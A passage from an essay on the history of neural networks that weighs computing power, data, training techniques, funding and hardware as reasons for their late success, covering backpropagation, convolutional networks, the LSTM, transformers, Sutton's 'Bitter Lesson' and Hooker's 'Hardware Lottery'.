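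This growth and Moravec's description of the years from 1960 to 1990 as flat can both be true, even though doubling every 21.3 months multiplies compute by about 120,000 over thirty years. Moravec was counting instructions per second, while the doubling time is for operations over a whole training run. Many people have to share a 1 MIPS computer that costs millions of dollars, but once it costs $10,000, one person can leave it running for a month, or 43,200 minutes. Total compute could therefore have grown enormously on machines that were no faster.

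The data can't settle the question, because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, and Sevilla and colleagues chose systems that had become famous or set records, which may well have had better computers than most. But the data are evidence against one part of Moravec's account, since a single trend fits reasonably well up to 2010, without a turn in 1990.

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since then to higher spending, with better hardware in a smaller role. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys has doubled only about every 20 months since 2023, close to the pace at which training compute grew before 2010, so developers are buying far more chips. Epoch AI tentatively suggests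 that experiments in the early 2010s had been small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly once they saw that scaling worked.

### From 7,291 digits to 1.2 million photographs

Backpropagation, which the 1986 paper publicised, calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error. In a chain with an input of 2 and two weights, 0.5 and 3, the middle value is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the output is 1 × 3 = 3. If the right answer is 4, the output is too low. Raising the second weight by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1, while raising the first by 0.1 would raise it by 0.6, because the middle value would rise by 0.2 and the second weight would triple that. Training should therefore adjust the first weight more.

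A program could find how each weight affects the network's error by changing the weights slightly, one at a time, and running the network again after each change, but a network with 60 million weights would then need 60 million runs for every correction. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, multiplying the effects together as it goes, and finds the effect of every weight with roughly as much computation as two extra runs.

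Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined backpropagation with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image. The method soon worked well enough for the narrow job of reading postal digits. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1% error rate when the network could reject about 9% of the digits.

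Recognising photographs required a much larger network. The first of the group's 1989 networks took in 256 pixels and used a dozen patterns in each of its early layers. AlexNet, which won the 2012 image contest, took in about 50,000 pixels in colour and used 96 patterns in its first layer alone. Each extra pattern adds a multiplication for every weight at every position in the image. Telling one breed of dog from another takes many patterns, and a network big enough to hold them would simply memorise its training pictures if it had only a few thousand. Neither more computing power nor more pictures would have achieved much alone.

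| Idea | System | Training data | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Digit reader, 1989 | 7,291 digits | One workstation, three days | About $6.5\times10^{10}$ |
| Convolutional network | AlexNet, 2012 | 1.2 million photographs | Two gaming graphics cards, five to six days | $4.7\times10^{17}$ |
| LSTM | First experiments, 1997 | Artificial sequences | Networks with a handful of memory cells | Not recorded |
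| LSTM | Google's English–French translator, 2014 | 12 million pairs of sentences | Eight graphics processors, about ten days | $5.6\times10^{19}$ |

The figures for 2012 and 2014 come from Epoch AI. The 1989 figure is based on six operations per connection for each digit, with 64,660 connections and 23 passes through the set of digits. By these estimates, AlexNet used about seven million times as much compute as the digit reader, and the 1989 workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train it.

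### The LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of what it has read to the next step. Training sends the error back through every step and multiplies it by some factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9, the error shrinks to about 1/38,000 of its original size after 100 steps, and the network can't learn that an early word mattered. With a factor of 1.1, the error grows almost 14,000-fold, which makes the updates so large that they ruin the weights.

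Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, the long short-term memory, or LSTM. It gives the network memory cells. In the form that became standard a few years later, a cell's content at step $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

1. The network proposes something new to store, $g_t$.
2. An input gate $i_t$, between 0 and 1, decides how much of it to let in.
3. A forget gate $f_t$ decides how much of the old content to keep. The 1997 version had no such gate, which amounts to fixing $f_t$ at 1.
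4. An output gate decides how much of the cell the rest of the network can use at this step.

While $f_t$ stays at 1, the error passes back through the cell without shrinking. A cell could store the fact that a sentence's subject is plural, keep it for twenty words, and output it at the verb. The network learns from examples when to open and close each gate.

The 1997 experiments used artificial puzzles, such as remembering two marked numbers in a long list and adding them, so they showed that the memory worked but not that it had practical uses. Translation requires a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and enough cells to hold a whole sentence. The 2014 translator, by Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google, had 384 million weights and slightly outscored a conventional statistical system. In 2016 Google put a larger LSTM translator into service. In Google's own tests on simple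 sentences, people found about 60% fewer errors in its translations than in those of the system it replaced.

The LSTM's success was brief. An LSTM must finish processing one word before starting the next, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle. The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training sentence at once. The paper reported better English–French translations than Google's LSTM for about a sixth of the training compute.

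### Other explanations for the delay

In talks during the 2010s, Geoffrey Hinton blamed the disappointments of the earlier decades on computers that were millions of times too slow, labelled datasets that were thousands of times too small, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong formula for each unit's output. His figure of "millions" is about right for the increase in computing from the digit reader to AlexNet, but the data grew only 165-fold.

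The rough calculation in the table below helps to separate the effect of computing power from other factors. It uses Moravec's speeds and generously assumes that each instruction performs one useful operation. Besides AlexNet, the table includes a set of traffic-sign networks that Dan Cireşan and colleagues published in 2011, which Epoch AI estimates at only $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations.

| Computer | Speed | Time for AlexNet | Time for traffic signs |
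|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI computer, 1960–1990 | 1 MIPS | 15,000 years | 31 years |
| Typical AI computer, 1998 | 500 MIPS | 30 years | 23 days |
| Typical AI computer, 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | 15 years | 11 days |
| Largest supercomputers, 1998 | About 3 million MIPS | 2 days | 6 minutes |

Slow computers are enough to explain the lack of success before 1990. By 2000 they no longer are, at least for the traffic-sign networks, so something else must account for part of the delay after that. Even if the estimate for those networks is ten times too low, an ordinary laboratory could have trained them in about four months. A supercomputer could have trained AlexNet, but supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody had a good reason to use one to label photographs.

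Older networks also lacked techniques that make deep networks easier to train. They passed each unit's result through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Through eight layers, with weights of about 1, this alone can shrink the error signal to 1/65,536 of its original size. AlexNet's units passed positive numbers on unchanged and replaced negative ones with zero. In its designers' test, this made a small network learn six times as fast. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed how to choose starting weights so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through the layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced memorising of the training data.

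All of these techniques would have run on a 1995 computer, but their absence was not the main obstacle, because old methods worked on fast machines without them. In 2010 Cireşan's group used a graphics card to train plain layered networks with ordinary backpropagation, the older activation curve and slightly distorted copies of the training digits. The networks misread only 0.35% of a standard test set, a record at the time. The newer techniques still mattered, because each got better results from the same computer. Sutskever's translator improved sharply when the team fed in the English sentences backwards, which brought the first words of the two languages closer together.

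One explanation for why these ideas paid off late is that researchers had too little data. ImageNet's builders collected photographs from the web and paid tens of thousands of people online to check the labels, which nobody could have done in 1990. A lack of data explains the delay well for photographs and translation, but not for handwritten digits, for which the Postal Service had supplied thousands of examples in the 1980s.

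Low funding and prestige may also have contributed to the delay. Textbooks had dropped neural networks, and according to Communications of the ACM, their revival happened largely outside MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It also repeats the writer Cade Metz's account of a project that Hinton began at Microsoft in 2009, in which he and two students took only months to match a speech recogniser that the company had worked on for more than a decade. This suggests that anyone who tried could have made the improvement. Graphics chips were also available early. Sevilla and colleagues trace their use in machine learning to 2005, and for convolutional networks to 2006, six years before AlexNet.

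Bell Labs is the best test of what support alone could have achieved. With money, postal data and even its own neural-network chips, its team produced a cheque reader. Neglect probably delayed the field by several years rather than decades.

Marvin Minsky's explanation for slow progress, that researchers were perfecting simple methods and neglecting common sense, fits badly with the success of much bigger versions of those methods. But he was right that faster machines don't make an unsuitable approach work. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch made the same point in the commentary on Moravec's paper. His example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had boasted of its machines' logical inferences per second, but "not much came out" of it.

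Better evidence would come from training networks with only the methods known in 1995, then adding modern data, techniques and amounts of compute, one at a time and in every combination. Andrej Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 reader is a small start, but it covers only digits, which the old network already read well.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and "The Hardware Lottery"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" in his March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers had built in their own understanding of the task. This helped at first and satisfied them, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning on a much larger scale.

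Rodney Brooks replied within a week. He pointed out that people had used their knowledge of vision to design the convolutional network so that it would recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and that they had also assembled the data and chosen the layers. He thought Sutton was counting only part of the work involved, and that computing could not keep getting cheaper at the old rate. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling also replied, arguing that built-in models remain necessary wherever data are scarce.

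A later experiment supports both sides. In 2020 a Google team tested an image-recognition transformer that had almost no built-in knowledge of how images work. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained first on 300 million. Built-in knowledge had compensated for a shortage of data, and it became less valuable as data grew. Sutton's rule describes the long run. LeCun had only 7,291 digit images and a workstation in 1989, so he was right to build in what he knew.

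Sara Hooker, then at Google, emphasized the kind of hardware rather than the amount. Her paper "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors do a few things at a time, whereas a neural network needs vast numbers of multiplications that can all happen at once. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games, happened to be good at this kind of work.

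Two systems from 2012 illustrate her argument. In July, Google published a network that had learned to detect cats, among other things, using 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. AlexNet, which followed in September, needed only two gaming graphics cards, though Epoch AI estimates that the two systems used similar amounts of compute ($6.0\times10^{17}$ operations for Google's network and $4.7\times10^{17}$ for AlexNet). Moravec had the reverse problem with the Connection Machine.

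Hooker's term "lottery" may overstate the role of luck. Researchers had trained support-vector machines on graphics chips by 2008, so that method could use the same hardware, yet neural networks gained more from it. The LSTM fits Hooker's account better, because graphics chips first made it useful and then gave an advantage to a rival that used more of their capacity.

### Who knew in 2000

Some people said at the time that computing power was the constraint. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, calculated that a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. He complained that colleagues had swept the problem "under the rug", partly for fear of losing their grants. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also started from estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first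 third of the 21st century.

Analogies with the brain were weak evidence, and Moravec's record gave sceptics reason to doubt him. In 1976 he thought computers could match the brain's power in ten years. By 1998 he had raised his original 1970s estimate of the speed required a hundredfold, to 100 million MIPS, and he expected cheap computers to reach it in the 2020s. That forecast was roughly right, since a good gaming card now comes close. But he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. A single Nvidia H100 chip exceeds his figure for the brain on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre in 2026 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

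Researchers could get stronger evidence by varying the amount of training data and measuring the result. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs fitted curves to a network's errors after training on small datasets to predict its errors after training on large ones. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", on up to a billion words of text. Most researchers at the time used a million or fewer. Accuracy was still rising at a billion, and Banko and Brill suggested that the field might do better to spend its money on collecting text than on inventing methods.

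A careful reader in 2001 could have known that more data would improve particular language programs, and could reasonably have guessed that it would help with other tasks. Nobody had shown that these gains would continue through another factor of a million, or that they would lead to anything like general ability. Even Moravec did not foresee which method would benefit. In the 1998 discussion he wrote that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed "much superior for robots". Someone who took his advice in 2000 would have bought the biggest computer they could afford, but might well have used it for a method other than neural networks.
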